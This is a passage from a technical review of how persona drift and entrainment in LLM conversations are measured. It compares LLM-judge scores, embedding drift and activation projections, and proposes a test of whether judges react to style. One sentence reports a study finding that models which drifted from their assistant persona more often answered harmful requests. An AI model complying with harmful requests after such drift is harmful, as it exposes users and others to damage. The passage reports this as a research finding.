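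Turns from the same dialogue are not independent, so a regression that treats them as independent usually makes its estimates look more certain than they are. A random intercept gives each dialogue its own average level, and a random slope gives it its own rate of change. Chen and colleagues' main regression had only random intercepts, but adding random slopes hardly changed the estimate of users' growth. When they resampled whole conversations, the 95% interval was 0.0021 to 0.0057 per turn. Mayor and colleagues could not fit random slopes because each call had only two measurements.

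Even a well-estimated average may not describe a typical dialogue. Users' similarity to GPT-4o rose on average, but it rose in only 50.2% of conversations. Averaging too early can also exaggerate an effect. When Ko and Geiping averaged each model's endpoints over all topics before measuring the distances, the measured contraction was 44.0% instead of 23.6%. Researchers should therefore calculate the change within each dialogue or topic first, then report its average and variation.

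## What persona-consistency scores measure

Whereas entrainment metrics compare a model's text with its partner's, persona-consistency scores compare the model with another standard, such as its persona description, its own earlier answers or its default behaviour. Studies of drift usually follow one such score through a conversation. An early study by Kenneth Li and colleagues in 2024 found significant drift from a model's instructions within eight rounds. Whether entrainment could lower a persona-consistency score depends on how researchers calculate it.

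Some papers use "persona drift" for a different problem. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to assistants that lose track of the user's preferences. Much of the paper's scoring concerns which preferences the assistant has stored, which reveals little about how the assistant itself speaks.

### Judging replies one at a time

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* defines three scores that rely on an LLM judge, Llama 3.1 70B. In each formula, J is 1 if the judge labels two texts consistent and 0 otherwise, and T is the number of replies.

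prompt-to-line = 1/T × Σ J(persona, reply)

The judge receives the persona description and one reply, without the rest of the conversation. It decides whether the intention behind the reply contradicts the description.

line-to-line = 1/(T − 1) × Σ min J(earlier reply, reply)

Here the judge receives the conversation so far but no persona description, and lists any earlier lines by the same speaker that clearly conflict with the new reply. Because the score is a minimum, one conflict gives the reply a 0. Later replies have more earlier lines to conflict with, which alone can lower their scores. If any two lines had a 1% chance of conflicting, the second reply would get a 0 1% of the time and the twentieth about 17% of the time.

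question-and-answer = 1/(T × K) × Σ Σ J(correct answer, model's answer)

For this score, the judge writes K multiple-choice questions (five in practice) about the persona. The model answers them at each point in the conversation, and the judge marks the answers.

The museum guide's casual reply breaks the instruction to use full, formal sentences, so the prompt-to-line judge may fail it. The line-to-line judge should pass it, because a change of tone doesn't contradict an earlier statement, but should fail the reply in which the guide claims to be only a visitor.

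Tone can hardly affect the question-and-answer score, since the model picks one of five options. But the persona description is in the prompt when the model answers, so it can look up the right option even if its ordinary replies no longer fit the role.

The scores can therefore disagree. When the small model Gemma 2 2B played students, it averaged 0.51 on prompt-to-line and 0.93 on line-to-line. One of the paper's sample dialogues suggests how this can happen. The character Ethan, who comes from Wisconsin and works for a brewery, claims to come from the Pacific Northwest and work in search and rescue. The prompt-to-line judge fails his first two replies. It passes the next three, although they continue the same invented career, because each sounds plausible for an environmentalist when read alone. A line-to-line judge would probably pass all five, since Ethan never contradicts himself.

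Another sample dialogue shows entrainment lowering a score. Deborah, a community liaison from West Virginia, is talking to Emilia, who lives near Duluth, Minnesota. Emilia picks up Deborah's phrase "As a community liaison, I find solace" and uses it to praise Duluth's parks. Deborah then repeats Emilia's whole sentence word for word in three replies in a row. The judge fails all three because they place her in Duluth, not because of their style, so her score is 2/5, or 0.4. If Emilia had praised nature in general, the judge would probably have passed the same copying.

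To check the judge, the researchers had thirty people rate dialogue snippets from 1 to 6 and counted ratings of 4 or more as consistent. The judge agreed with people on 75–90% of prompt-to-line decisions, depending on the task, but on only 50–78% of question-and-answer decisions. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The paper's text gives an average kappa of 0.40 between the judge and people and 0.06 among the people themselves, while its table gives 0.55 and 0.30.

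Whichever figures are right, the human raters often disagreed about what counts as consistent, so agreement with them is a loose standard for the judge. Agreement also can't show that the judge ignores style, because the raters may react to style too. The paper's introduction treats sudden changes of style as inconsistencies, but the judge's instructions cover only intentions and contradictions.

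### Asking the same questions again

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, a system for generating dialogues between two models, let the model answer in its own words. Before the conversation, they ask the model playing a client three questions: what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. They ask again during the conversation, in a separate copy so that the answers don't affect the dialogue. The score for each question compares the embeddings of the two answers:

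drift = 1 − cosine similarity(first answer, later answer)

The result is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and can reach 2 if they point in opposite directions.

Any change in the answer's embedding counts as drift, because no judge checks whether the answer still fits the persona. The method therefore needs embeddings that barely change when an answer is paraphrased, which Luo and Laban call a standard assumption. Suppose the museum guide first answers, "I value accuracy and the care of our objects," and later answers, "gotta get the facts right and look after the jars, like that wine one". The guide's values are the same, but the casual style and the mention of something from the conversation could each change the embedding.

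Luo and Laban compared two ways of showing a model the conversation so far, one with standard role labels and one that marked each message as the model's own or its partner's. The second format lowered drift by 0.006 to 0.042, depending on the model and the question. If switching from formal to casual wording moved an embedding by 0.03, a change in style alone could produce a difference of that size. A researcher can estimate the effect of style by rewriting the first answers in the partner's style, without changing their content, and measuring how far the embeddings move.

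The personas in this study also specify a politeness style, such as formal or blunt, but none of the three questions covers it. A blunt client that became polite would have drifted from its persona, but an embedding that ignored style would not detect the change.

Luo and Laban also measure "echoing", in which a model abandons its own role and takes on the language, perspective or goals of its partner. An LLM judge reads the whole conversation and both role descriptions, then decides whether any message shows echoing. Because this definition of failure includes taking on the partner's language, strong entrainment could count as echoing even if the model's facts and goals stay the same.

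With standard labels, the judge flagged echoing in 4–76% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. With the other format, it still flagged 3–24%, but human annotators found no echoing. At least part of the echoing therefore came from how the history was labelled, and many of the judge's detections with the other format were false positives.

An earlier check could easily have missed those false alarms. In a sample with standard labels, people found echoing in 97% of the conversations that the judge flagged. But the published agreement figures imply that roughly 86% of that sample contained echoing, which left few conversations for the judge to flag wrongly. It is unclear whether shared wording caused the false alarms.

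### Questionnaires for observers and for the model

Leins and colleagues adapt a psychological questionnaire that an observer normally fills in about another person. Four models play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four LLM judges read those messages without seeing the persona description and rate 18 symptoms from 0 to 3. The researchers average the judges' ratings for each symptom and add up the averages for a total from 0 to 54. They define drift as a change from the total for the first four messages.

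In 200 conversations without any intervention, the average fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages. Leins and colleagues also tested prompts against this decline, in another 1,000 conversations:

- Repeating the full persona description slowed the later decline by 35–38%.
- A general reminder to follow the persona slowed it by 22–27%.
- An instruction written by another model, which saw which symptoms had faded, slowed it by 87%.

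The last result may be too favourable, because the same 18 items were used to guide the instructions and to measure their success. Intervening only after the score had dropped worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule.

At least some of the student's manner of speech is part of this persona. According to its description, the student interrupts others and responds impulsively, which can show in how it writes as well as in the events it describes. The friend is instructed to listen attentively, write one to three sentences and keep to school topics. A student that adopted this orderly style could seem less impulsive, and a shorter reply would have room for fewer symptoms.

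The persona reminders could also raise the score through wording alone. The full description mentions careless mistakes and missed deadlines, and models tend to repeat words from their prompt. Scores held roughly steady between consecutive ratings when a scheduled reminder separated them, and fell by about five points otherwise. That five-point drop includes the steep decline at the start, before any reminder. But the general reminder had a similar short-term effect without naming any symptoms, so repeated wording probably isn't the whole explanation.

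The four judges applied the questionnaire similarly, with a reliability of 0.90 for a single judge, where 1 is perfect. People might still rate the student differently, and the judges could all react to style in the same way.

Other researchers question the model itself, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did with their fictional characters. If the answers are numbers on a scale, style cannot directly affect them. But such self-reports can miss drift. Leins and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models kept giving answers that fitted the persona when asked directly, while the persona faded from their unprompted behaviour.

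### Projecting internal activations

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measure drift from the activations inside a model, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as reviewer, bard and ghost, and also as the ordinary assistant. For each role, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of the replies that expressed it. The axis is then a simple difference:

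axis = average activation as assistant − average activation in other roles

A new reply's score is how far its averaged activations lie along this axis. A lower score means the model is further from its default assistant persona.

The score therefore works for measuring how consistently a model acts as an assistant, but not how consistently it plays an assigned character. If the museum guide dropped its role and answered like an ordinary chatbot, its score would rise. To study the guide, a researcher would need an axis built from good and bad portrayals of it.

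In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. An embedding of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the score of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the score moved from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on its previous position.

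That finding looks much like a response to the partner, but it doesn't isolate style, because embeddings also capture topic. Some of the lowest scores followed requests for a particular literary voice. If a user asks for an ironic passage and the model writes one, it has done its job as an assistant, but its reply still scores as a departure from the persona.

The axis probably reflects style to some extent, because bards and ghosts speak differently from reviewers, and averaging over all the tokens of their replies includes those differences. When Lu and colleagues pushed activations far from the assistant end, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, poetic prose. This shows that moving along the axis changes style, but not that a change of style alone would move the score. The axis captures more than style. In a separate test, models whose first reply lay further from the assistant end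 were more likely to answer a harmful request in the second (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52).

### Register in coding sessions

Ding and colleagues measured the model's manner of speaking. They collected 57 long sessions in which people worked with coding assistants. At chosen points, they copied the session's context, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so that the original session was unaffected. They also asked the question after meaningless filler text of the same length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3, without being told whether the session or the filler had preceded it.

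drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

One question is about the model's favourite programming language. Answering "I don't have personal preferences" scores 3, while picking Python and giving reasons scores 0. So "register" here includes whether the model claims to have preferences, as well as its tone. A model playing a museum guide would score badly on this scale for having a favourite jar, even if the persona description had given it one.

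In one session tested on 23 models, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. In a September 2026 extension, gaps ranged from 0.01 for GPT-6 to 1.20 for Claude Opus 5. Among six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.61 for questions about the model as a coder but 0.09 for questions such as "Who are you?". The models still identified themselves as AI assistants.

To check the judge, Ding and colleagues counted six features of each answer, including hedging phrases, dashes, paragraph breaks and length. The combination of features that varied most tended to be higher in answers that the judge scored as drifted. They present this as evidence that the drift is real and not a product of the judge. It also shows that the judge's score correlates with style and length, which is reasonable for a measure of register but would be a problem if someone read the score as a measure of identity. The check is also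 partly circular, because the judge's scale rewards hedging.

The size of the effect depends on the judge. For one model, the average gap across all 57 sessions ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 with five different judges, so even its direction varied.

Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work shifted the register about as much as the real session did, so the gap doesn't measure adaptation to a particular partner either. The sessions also contained replies from an earlier coding assistant, often a different model from the one under test, so the tested model may have continued that assistant's register rather than adapted to the user.

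One experiment suggests that a score based on a model's text and one based on its activations can move in opposite directions. Ding and colleagues pushed the activations of Qwen 3 32B back toward the assistant end of the axis from Lu and colleagues. The projection onto that axis recovered, but the judge's score fell by 0.24 instead of rising. Ding and colleagues tested only four strengths, including zero, and did not check whether the push made the writing worse. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the two scores as interchangeable.

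### Expected exposure to entrainment

In the table, exposure means how far a score could move if the model took on its partner's wording but kept the same facts, goals and role. Only direct experiments can measure this exposure.

| Score | What it reads | Is style part of the persona? | Expected exposure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-line | Persona description and one reply | Only if the description mentions it | Low, or high if the persona specifies a style | Inferred; one published dialogue shows a loss from a copied fact |
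| Line-to-line | The speaker's earlier lines and one reply | No | Low | Inferred |
| Question-and-answer | Multiple-choice answers | Only if a question asks about it | Very low | Inferred |
| Embedding distance | Free-text answers to three questions | Yes, but the questions don't ask about it | Medium to high | Inferred |
| Echoing judge | Whole conversation and both roles | Yes, the partner's language counts as failure | High | Inferred from the definition; data show false alarms but not their cause |
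| Observer questionnaire | Four recent messages | Partly, through traits such as impulsiveness | Medium | Inferred |
| Self-report on a number scale | The model's chosen numbers | Only if an item asks about it | Very low | Inferred |
| Assistant Axis projection | Activations during a reply | Not explicitly, but the roles differ in style | Medium | Data show a strong link to the user's latest message; the share due to style is inferred |
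| Register score | Answer to an unrelated question | Yes, by definition | High | Data show a link to style and length; the partner's influence is inferred |

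## Testing whether LLM judges of persona react to style and length

Most of the exposures in the table above are inferred from how each score works. Measuring them requires changing how a reply is written while keeping its persona content the same, then doing the reverse. Two studies of persona judges come close to this but don't separate the writing from the content.

### Judges that have to identify the speaker

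*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether LLM judges can tell which character is speaking, because a judge that can't do this can hardly rate how well a model plays that character. Each item contains two turns of dialogue from a novel, a Chinese screenplay or a video in which someone explains a topic to people at five levels, from child to expert. The judge sees the first speaker's name, reads profiles of four candidates for the second speaker (five for the videos) and gives each candidate a probability. In the novels and screenplays, the wrong candidates are characters with similar profiles.

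Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, chose the right character in 68.8% of items, and GPT-4o did so in 40.9%. Twenty people averaged 90.8%.

The models answered all 28,565 items, while the people answered 50 that DeepSeek-R1 had got confidently wrong, and an item that is hard for one model may be easy for a person. Zhou and colleagues had also discarded every item on which another model, Qwen-max, gave the right character more than 50%, so models would score higher on ordinary dialogue. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better too. Some of the errors may also be in the test itself. One published example marks Tywin Lannister as the right answer although the explanation supports his son Tyrion, and another lists Huckleberry Finn twice under different names.

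The published mistakes are more informative about style than the averages. In one, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the unknown speaker replies to Harry by name. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione 75% and Ron 10%, saying the reply was too measured for Ron. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models attend to speaking style, whereas people work out who is talking to whom and why. They picked these cases by hand, and a model's explanation may not reveal what determined its answer. Still, a judge that identifies characters by their voice would probably also mark down a museum guide who gets every fact right but adopts a visitor's casual style.

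### Separate scores for framing, stance and style

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, compared ordinary judges, which rate a response's fit with a persona from 1 to 5, with a method called PRISM. In PRISM, the judge separately assesses the response's task framing (what it is trying to do), its stance toward the other person and its linguistic style. For each, the judge chooses between "fits the persona", "unclear" and "doesn't fit". The PRISM score is the average probability that the model assigns to "fits the persona" across the three questions.

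The researchers tested both methods on groups of responses in which only one fits the persona. In the hardest set, the alternatives express a neighbouring trait, such as extraversion instead of agreeableness. The table shows the results for this set. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fitting response outscores a randomly chosen one that doesn't fit, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 50%.

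| Judge | AUC | Fitting response ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, direct rating | 58.2% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1, PRISM | 67.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, direct rating | 68.6% | 36.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, PRISM | 76.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.4, direct rating | 78.0% | 44.6% |
| People | 87.8% | 75.0% |

The last column exaggerates the benefit of splitting the question. It counts a tie for first place as a failure, and a five-point scale produces many ties, while averaged probabilities almost never tie. Random scores without ties would put the right response first in a third of these groups, so Llama's 3.9% is mostly due to ties. On AUC, PRISM still improves Llama and Qwen by 7 to 9 points, but GPT-5.4 does slightly better with a direct rating than either does with PRISM.

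The human figures come from three graduate students who rated 50 groups from each set. Their ratings agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57 to 0.69 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The students outperformed every LLM judge on the hard set, though on a much smaller sample.

This study can't show whether judges overreact to style, because it defines style as part of the persona. In a set based on described characters, the style question alone did about as well as all three questions together. Among pairs of responses from the same group, it ranked the fitting response higher in 90–92% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 87–91% for the full method. One of these characters is an innocent, adventurous Pinocchio, and one of the wrong responses begins "Indeed, observing wildlife can be a serene experience." A judge that relied only on tone could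 do well on such a test but fail badly on a persona whose style can vary.

### What agreement with people can show

Many researchers defend a judge by showing that it agrees with human raters. *From Facts to Insights* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of memory systems for role-playing models, reports some of the closest agreement. GPT-5.1 rated responses from 1 to 5 on information, logic, consistency with the character and conversational attractiveness. On 200 questions, its ratings correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, whose ratings correlated with each other at 0.88.

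Those figures are good evidence that the judge follows the rubric much as people do. They don't rule out that the judge and the annotators react to style in the same way, which the rubric partly requires. Consistency includes the character's tone, and the attractiveness score penalises numbered lists, bold text and phrases such as "in summary". If the judge and both annotators take a point off every casual reply, the correlation rises. The published correlations are also averages over the four ratings, so the correlation for consistency alone could be weaker.

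Zhang and colleagues also report over 99% agreement between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. This figure compares each system's average scores, such as 4.37 and 4.39 for consistency. Two judges could have the same average while disagreeing about every reply, for example if one rates two replies 3 and 5 and the other rates them 5 and 3.

Even a small reaction to style by the judge could matter, because the systems' scores are so close. The best new system scored 4.37 for consistency and the best older one 4.19. If the new system's replies were more formal and the judge added 0.2 points for formality, that would account for the whole difference.

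### Indirect evidence from other kinds of judging

Experiments on general-purpose judges have varied style and length more directly. The judges in these experiments rated the quality of answers or ideas rather than personas, so the results show how judges can react to style and length, but not how large the effect is in persona scoring.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown (markup for headings, bullet points and bold text). The style bias is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, averaged over both orders of presentation. The judges also compared answers averaging 64 words with padded versions averaging 178. A positive length bias means they preferred the longer answer.

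| Judge | Style bias | Style bias, creative writing only | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.45 | −0.04 |

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be reasonable. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five LLM judges chose it 73–97% of the time. The two people, one of whom was Soumik, agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so their 57% is a rough baseline.

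The bias was weakest for creative writing, which is the closest of the five topics to role-play. The study did not compare formal with casual language, the change that matters most for the museum guide. Its judges also compared two answers side by side, which makes a difference in format easier to notice than rating one reply at a time.

The length results differ in direction as well as size, though Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of only 6 verdicts in 50. All five judges usually recognised when a longer answer was better, preferring the complete version in 88–100% of cases when Soumik cut good answers to about 40% of their length.

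This study also shows that an LLM judge can agree more with people without becoming less biased by style. A more elaborate prompt raised Claude's agreement with human preferences from 58.0% to 69.5% on a standard set of questions, but its style bias also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, used a design that would also work well for testing judges of persona. They took 600 scientific ideas from conference papers and made 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, for instance by adding grand claims or extra words. Others changed the substance by removing the supporting detail, introducing a logical flaw or adding information. A plain paraphrase controlled for the effect of rewriting itself.

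Four general-purpose judges' scores for the restyled versions differed from their scores for the paraphrase by 0.57 points on average. This average ignores the direction of each difference, so random variation in the scores increases it. The judges scored the version with better substance higher in only 50% of comparisons. When the better version was plain and the worse one had persuasive packaging, the better one scored higher 55% of the time. Ties counted as failures here too, so these judges were not necessarily guessing.

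A judge can show low sensitivity to style because it gives everything nearly the same score, which makes it useless. When one specialised reviewing model received background papers from the idea's field, its scores differed by only 0.08 points between styles, but it never scored the better version higher.

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, had a model rewrite wrong answers to exploit possible biases, such as a preference for novelty. The rewrites raised the error rates of seven small open judges by an average of 6.9 percentage points, and they report that added length does not explain the rise. But they kept only the biases that had raised a judge's error rate on the same questions, so the average had to be positive and probably overstates the effect.

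### A rewrite test for persona judges

The design that Ji and colleagues used can be adapted to measure how a particular judge reacts to manner, length and broken persona facts. Suppose the persona description says that the guide has worked in the museum for twelve years but doesn't mention how the guide speaks. The researcher collects about 100 of the guide's replies and makes five versions of each:

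- Original: "That vessel held wine at banquets. I have shown it to visitors for twelve years."
- Paraphrase: "At banquets, that vessel contained wine. For twelve years, I have been showing it to visitors."
- Partner's manner: "that jar held wine at banquets, been showing it to visitors for 12 yrs"
- Broken fact: "That vessel held wine at banquets. I have shown it to visitors for twelve days."
- Short: "It held wine at banquets. I have shown it for twelve years."
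- Long: "The vessel that you are asking about held wine at banquets. I have been showing it to visitors here for the past twelve years."

The judge should score every version in a separate request, in random order and without being told how it was made. If the judge normally reads the whole conversation, the researcher should rewrite all the guide's turns, because the judge might penalise a single casual reply among formal ones for the sudden change rather than for its style. Ideally, a model other than the judge should do the rewriting, since the judge may favour its own wording.

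The table shows invented average scores from three judges on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Version | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Paraphrase | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Partner's manner | 6.4 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Broken fact | 5.4 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Short | 7.4 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Long | 8.3 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The paraphrase is the right reference point because it went through the same rewriting process. Compared with it, Judge A deducts 1.5 points for the partner's manner and 2.5 for a false statement about the persona, so its penalty for manner is 60% as large. Judge B deducts only 0.2 for manner, but it also deducts only 0.3 for the false statement, so its stability is of little use. Judge C deducts 0.2 for manner and 2.5 for the false statement, and is the only one of the three that clearly separates manner from content.

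Average scores can hide how often a judge ranks individual replies wrongly, so a stricter test uses the same scores to compare two versions of each reply. The version in the partner's manner is true to the persona and the version with the broken fact is not, so a good judge should nearly always score the first higher.

These shifts help interpret a drift study. Suppose Judge A's scores for the guide fall by 1.0 point during a conversation, and the guide's style moves two thirds as far toward the visitor's as it did in the rewrites. If the effect is proportional, the change in style alone would lower the score by two thirds of Judge A's 1.5-point shift, or 1.0, which is the entire drop. The same change would lower Judge C's score by only about 0.1.

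If the shifts within individual replies have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 100 replies give a standard error of 0.15. Judge C's shift of −0.2 would then have a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.1, so there may be no effect. The interval is wider if some of the replies come from the same dialogue. Scoring the originals twice shows how much of the variation comes from noise in the judge's scoring.

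#### Checking the rewrites

Rewriting a text to change its manner can accidentally change its content. When Ji and colleagues checked their restyled ideas, about 93% had kept their substance, but only 87.5% had when the rewrite combined several kinds of hype. In the museum example, if 7% of the casual versions lost a persona fact and each loss lowered the score by 2.5 points, the average would fall by 0.18, which would account for nearly all of Judge C's apparent reaction to manner.

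To catch such errors, the researcher can list the facts, goals and attitudes in each original reply. Two people who don't know the test's purpose then mark which of these the rewrite keeps and whether it adds anything. The researcher should discard failed rewrites before looking at any scores. The researcher can also use the metrics for function words, formality and length to confirm that the casual version moved closer to the partner and that the broken-fact version did not change on these measures.

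Researchers need to decide in advance how severe the broken fact will be, since "I am a visitor" is a worse failure than getting the number of years wrong. Otherwise, they could make any judge look insensitive to style by comparing a failure of style with a severe factual error. Using several facts of different importance makes the comparison fairer.

### When a judge should react to manner

To check whether a judge penalises a casual manner only when the persona rules it out, the researcher can score the same replies under two persona descriptions, one that requires formality and one that doesn't mention it. If Judge C takes off 2.0 points for casual writing under the first description and 0.2 under the second, it is applying the description. If Judge A takes off 1.5 under both, it is penalising casual writing regardless of the persona. Under a third description, of a guide who chats casually,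 the formal version should score lower.

A judge should also mark down a long reply from a persona described as terse, and a very short reply from one described as talkative.

Many persona descriptions don't specify how the persona should speak but still create expectations about it. Most readers would probably expect a museum guide to be fairly polite, for example. Human ratings of the same rewrites can show how much of the judge's reaction is reasonable. If people take off 0.5 points for the casual version and Judge A takes off 1.5, the judge's excess penalty is 1.0 point.

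For some personas, a rewrite can't fully separate style from content. Leins and colleagues, for example, simulated an impulsive student. Tidying that student's sentences would remove some of the impulsiveness, so the judge would be right to give a lower score. Researchers can still test the judge on facts that don't depend on style, such as the student's age or school, but they have to decide which traits the style is supposed to express.

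### Reducing the effect of style and length

The most useful change to a rubric is to score content and manner separately and report both scores. Averaging them brings the problem back. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that PRISM gave the guide's casual reply 0.9 for framing, 0.8 for stance and 0.1 for style. The average would be 0.6, with most of the loss due to style. PRISM also has no question about facts, because Li and colleagues treat factual consistency as a different problem. A guide who politely and formally claims to be a visitor could therefore score well, so a rubric for this persona needs a separate question about facts and role. PRISM requires token probabilities, so it won't work with many commercial models.

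Telling a judge to think about style seems to do little. In the study by Ji and colleagues, the average difference between styles was 0.58 points with such a prompt and 0.57 without it. Giving the judge a description of each text's style, written by a separately trained model, reduced the difference only to 0.50, but it raised the share of comparisons won by the text with better substance from 50% to 76%. The model that wrote the descriptions was trained on scientific ideas, so a persona study would need to train its own.

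In Soumik's tests, asking the judge for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. It lowered Claude's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, but it moved GPT-4o's length bias from −0.04 to 0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to 0.06. A researcher who changes the judge's prompt should therefore repeat the whole rewrite test, including the short and long versions.

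Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before a judge sees them. Removing markdown is easy and hardly affects content. Rewriting every reply in one neutral style goes further and would suit a score meant to measure only facts and role. However, each rewrite can introduce errors, and the judge can no longer assess whether the model kept its persona's voice.

Adjusting scores for length works best with an estimate of the judge's reaction to length from the rewrite test. A regression on ordinary replies would mix that reaction with real differences in content, because a reply that has lost much of its persona may also be shorter. In the invented example, the long versions have twice as many words as the short ones, and Judge A scores them 0.9 points higher. If the guide's replies shrink by half during a conversation, about 0.9 points of any drop in score could come from length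 alone. Each judge needs its own adjustment, since the five judges in Soumik's study differed in whether length raised or lowered their scores.

Using several judges reduces errors that differ between them, but not errors they share, so one judge that passes the rewrite test is better than a panel that fails it. A majority vote among Soumik's five judges would still favour markdown, because four of them strongly preferred it. Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. Zhou and colleagues took majority votes over three or five answers from the same model and saw almost no improvement in identifying speakers.

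Human spot checks are most informative when they focus on replies whose style and content would suggest different scores. In a random sample, most replies may be both formal and correct, so a judge can agree with people on all of them whether it reacts to style or to content. The checkers should answer the same separate questions as the judge, and at least two people should read each reply, because raters often disagree about personas. A few dozen casual but accurate replies, mixed with formal ones that break the role, would quickly expose a judge like Judge A.

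## Comparing entrainment metrics with persona-consistency scores

A judge that passes the rewrite test can still give lower persona scores as entrainment rises, because a model that takes on its partner's language may really be losing its persona. Finding out how often entrainment and persona loss occur together requires measuring both in the same dialogues, which few researchers have done.

### GPT-3.5 agents that read a partner's story

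Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) made an early attempt at this comparison in *LLM Agents in Interaction*. They created two groups of agents from GPT-3.5. The prompt for the "creative" agents described a character who was extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience. The prompt for the "analytical" agents described the opposite of all five traits. Each agent rated 44 statements about itself, such as "Is talkative", from 1 to 5. It then wrote a personal story of about 800 words and answered the questionnaire again. In the interactive version, the story prompt also included a story by an agent from the other group.

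The researchers counted 62 LIWC word categories in each story and trained a simple classifier to predict from the counts which group had written it. It classified 98.5% of the stories correctly when agents wrote alone, but only 66.15% when they were shown a partner's story. These figures match 128 and 86 correct answers out of 130, and the 95% interval for the lower figure is roughly 58% to 74%. The groups were still distinguishable, since that interval is above the 50% or so expected from guessing.

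A fall in accuracy doesn't show which group adapted. Frisch and Giulianelli conclude that the creative agents adapted more, because they now used more words for sadness and other negative emotions, which had been typical of the analytical agents. The published correlations suggest that the two groups partly swapped vocabularies. Trait scores mostly reflect which group an agent belongs to, and when agents wrote alone, those with higher extraversion scores used more positive-emotion words (a correlation of 0.70). With a partner's story in view, the correlation was −0.23. For four of the five traits, the correlation changed sign in all five of the word categories that had correlated most strongly with the trait. One would expect this if the story in the prompt influenced the tone more than the persona did.

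The questionnaire gave a different picture. The table shows average scores, where the maximum is between 40 and 50 depending on the trait.

| Trait | Creative agents, throughout | Analytical, before writing | Analytical, after writing alone | Analytical, after writing with a partner's story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 35 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| Agreeableness | 41 | 11 | 21 | 18 |
| Conscientiousness | 36–37 | 18 | 32 | 26 |
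| Neuroticism | 16 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Openness | 47 | 15 | 29 | 22 |

The creative agents adapted their language more than the analytical agents did, yet their answers hardly changed. The analytical agents' answers moved toward those of the creative group, but on agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness they moved further when the agents had written alone. Frisch and Giulianelli therefore describe the analytical agents as inconsistent rather than as aligning with their partners.

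The analytical persona may simply be harder for a model to keep. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, found that five other models had trouble expressing antagonistic and unconscientious characters, and linked this to a tendency toward socially desirable answers. The creative persona is closer to how chat models usually present themselves, so its answers might have stayed the same with any partner, or with no partner. Reusens and colleagues also found that personas are more consistent in structured tasks. A persona could therefore look more stable in a questionnaire than in a story even without entrainment.

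*LLM Agents in Interaction* is weak evidence about drift in real conversations. The interaction was a single turn in which an agent read a story and wrote another. The prompt introduced the partner's story only as the "last response to question", so the agents may not have treated it as coming from a partner. Both personas were extreme, and the model used, GPT-3.5, is now very old. The study had no comparison story by an unrelated agent, so it can't give a partner-specific increment. It also reports results by group, so it doesn't show whether the agents that adapted most were the ones whose answers changed.

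Another difficulty is that the researchers use the same word counts to measure both how well an agent expresses its persona and how closely it aligns with its partner. On these counts, more entrainment means less persona by definition, and only the questionnaire provides a separate check. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), a paper on companion chatbots, cites the study as evidence that linguistic alignment often reduces persona consistency. That is a fair summary if an agent's way of writing is part of its persona, but the creative agents' questionnaire answers don't support it.

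### Why later evidence is still thin

Later studies have measured more, but none of those discussed here correlates a partner-specific entrainment metric with a separate persona score, turn by turn.

Ko and Geiping come closest to comparing the two kinds of measure. In their debates, each model also rated its own stance on the topic from 1 to 5 after every turn. When Gemini and GPT models debated other models, their replies for and against the topic ended up close together in the embedding space, and their stated stances softened too. Grok's replies for the two sides also became similar, but its stated stances stayed apart. Ko and Geiping suggest that similar text may have gone with a weaker assigned position in some models but not in Grok. They don't calculate how closely the two measures agree.

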